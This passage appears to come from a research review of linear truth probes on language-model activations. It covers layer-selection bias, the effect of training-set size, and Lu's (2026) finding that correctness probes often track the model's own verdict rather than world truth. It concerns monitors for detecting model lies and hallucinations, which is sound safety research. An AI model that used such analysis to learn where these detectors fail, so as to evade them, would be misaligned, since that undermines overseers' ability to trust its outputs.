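Researchers usually train a probe at every layer. If they report the one with the best held-out score, some of that score may be luck. With 100 true and 100 false test statements, an uninformative probe's AUROC has a standard error of about 0.04, so the best of 32 independent uninformative probes would score about 0.58 on average, compared with 0.5 for a single one. Probes at neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the real inflation is smaller.

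Choosing the layer by its held-out score has a larger effect when the ranking reverses partway through a network, as it does for negation. The best held-out score then shows that a suitable layer exists, but finding it requires labels from the held-out cells. One solution is to choose the layer by a rule that uses only the training distribution, as Mallen and colleagues did.

Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, instead averages the AUROC over every layer between 40% and 80% of a network's depth. This avoids selecting the peak layer, but an average can hide a reversal between layers, so readers still need the layer-by-layer curves, which Lu also plots.

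The amount of training data matters as well. Suppose the true and false averages are a distance $\delta$ apart, the noise has standard deviation 1 in each of $d$ dimensions, and a difference-in-means probe trains on $n$ examples of each class. Errors in the two averages tilt the probe's direction, and the separation along it falls from $\delta$ to about

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{\delta^2+2d/n}}.$$

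With $\delta=4$ and $d=4096$, a probe trained on 175 examples per class has an expected AUROC of about 0.92, and one trained on 350 has about 0.96. These training set sizes are roughly those of the ally-fitted and mixed-fitted probes in the secret-bit game. If the activations vary along only 200 dimensions, the expected scores are nearly equal, at 0.996 and 0.997.

The formula also shows that a small training set pulls the expected score towards 0.5 but not past it, so the smaller number of ally trials can't explain Jayabahu's near-zero scores. To check whether size explains a less extreme difference, one can draw random subsets of the larger training set that match the smaller one in size, refit the probe on each, and compare the average score with the smaller set's.

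### Correct answers and answers the model endorses

World truth can also coincide with the model's own classification of answers as true or false. If a model classifies nearly every answer in a dataset correctly, a probe trained on correct and incorrect answers might detect which answers the model would classify as true. Lu separates the two with the same four-cell design, using the model's classification in place of context truth.

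| Answer to "What is 14 × 14?" | Correct? | Does the model call it correct? | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 | yes | yes | agreement |
| 196 | yes | no | disagreement |
| 197 | no | yes | disagreement |
| 197 | no | no | agreement |

The questions were mathematics problems and requests to name the actor who played a film character. Four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times, and Lu kept the questions that had produced both right and wrong answers. Lu then took one right and one wrong answer to each question and asked the model, in a separate turn for each, whether it believed the answer was correct. Lu kept the pair only if the probability of "Yes" was at least 0.7 or at most 0.3 for each answer. The activations come from the last token of the answer, which precedes the request for a verdict.

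Lu first built an ordinary difference-in-means probe from the correctness labels alone and applied it to the disagreement cells of the other subject. In all eight transfers, the probe tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that the model rejected. The AUROC for this reversed ranking was between 0.567 and 0.874.

A second analysis weights the four cells equally, which produces separate directions for correctness and the verdict. The table shows how well each direction ranks its own label in the disagreement cells. The last column covers MMLU and TruthfulQA, two sets of exam-style questions that Lu didn't use for fitting.

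| Direction | Between mathematics and films (8 transfers) | To MMLU and TruthfulQA (16 transfers) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.572–0.928 | 0.544–0.823 |
| Correctness | 0.167–0.441 | 0.206–0.487 |

The answer's length and its probability under the model don't explain the contrast. After Lu removed what these two could predict, the verdict direction still did better in all eight transfers between mathematics and films.

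It may seem odd that equal weighting doesn't fix the correctness direction. In the four-average model, let $\mathbf{b}$ be the vector for correctness and $\mathbf{a}$ the vector for the verdict. Balanced training gives the direction $\mathbf{b}$, which ranks the disagreement cells correctly if

$$\mathbf{b}\cdot(\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{a})=B^2-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}>0.$$

This always holds when the vectors are at right angles, but it can fail when they overlap. If $\mathbf{a}$ is three times as long as $\mathbf{b}$ and the angle between them is 60°, then $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}=1.5B^2$ and the ranking reverses. In Lu's results, the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in seven of eight tests on new questions from its own subject, which suggests this kind of overlap. Balancing the cells removes aliasing, but a difference-in-means probe still responds to an overlapping feature.

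Logistic regression can tilt its direction to cancel such an overlap, but Lu tested only differences between averages, so the results don't show that correctness is unreadable. In a further analysis of all four cells, correct answers scored higher along the correctness direction when the verdict and the question were held fixed, though the verdict had a larger effect.

Whether this is a fault depends on the probe's purpose. A probe that follows the model's verdict will miss the confident errors that a hallucination detector should catch. A lie detector arguably should follow the verdict, because a lie is a statement that the speaker doesn't believe. But a "Yes" in a later turn is imperfect evidence of belief because, as Lu notes, it may reflect commitment to an answer already given. The sample is also unusual, since it contains only questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes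 wrong but judges confidently.

Most truth-probe datasets consist of simple facts, for which world truth and the model's verdict nearly always match. A probe that seems to rank statements in a reversing context by world truth may therefore be ranking them by what the model would say about them in an ordinary context. To check, an experimenter can ask for the model's verdicts in a separate conversation, include statements that the model gets wrong, and score those statements separately. There may be few of them. In one of Lu's control analyses, OLMo-3-7B rejected only four correct MMLU answers. With four examples in one class, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of at least 0.14, however many examples the other class has.
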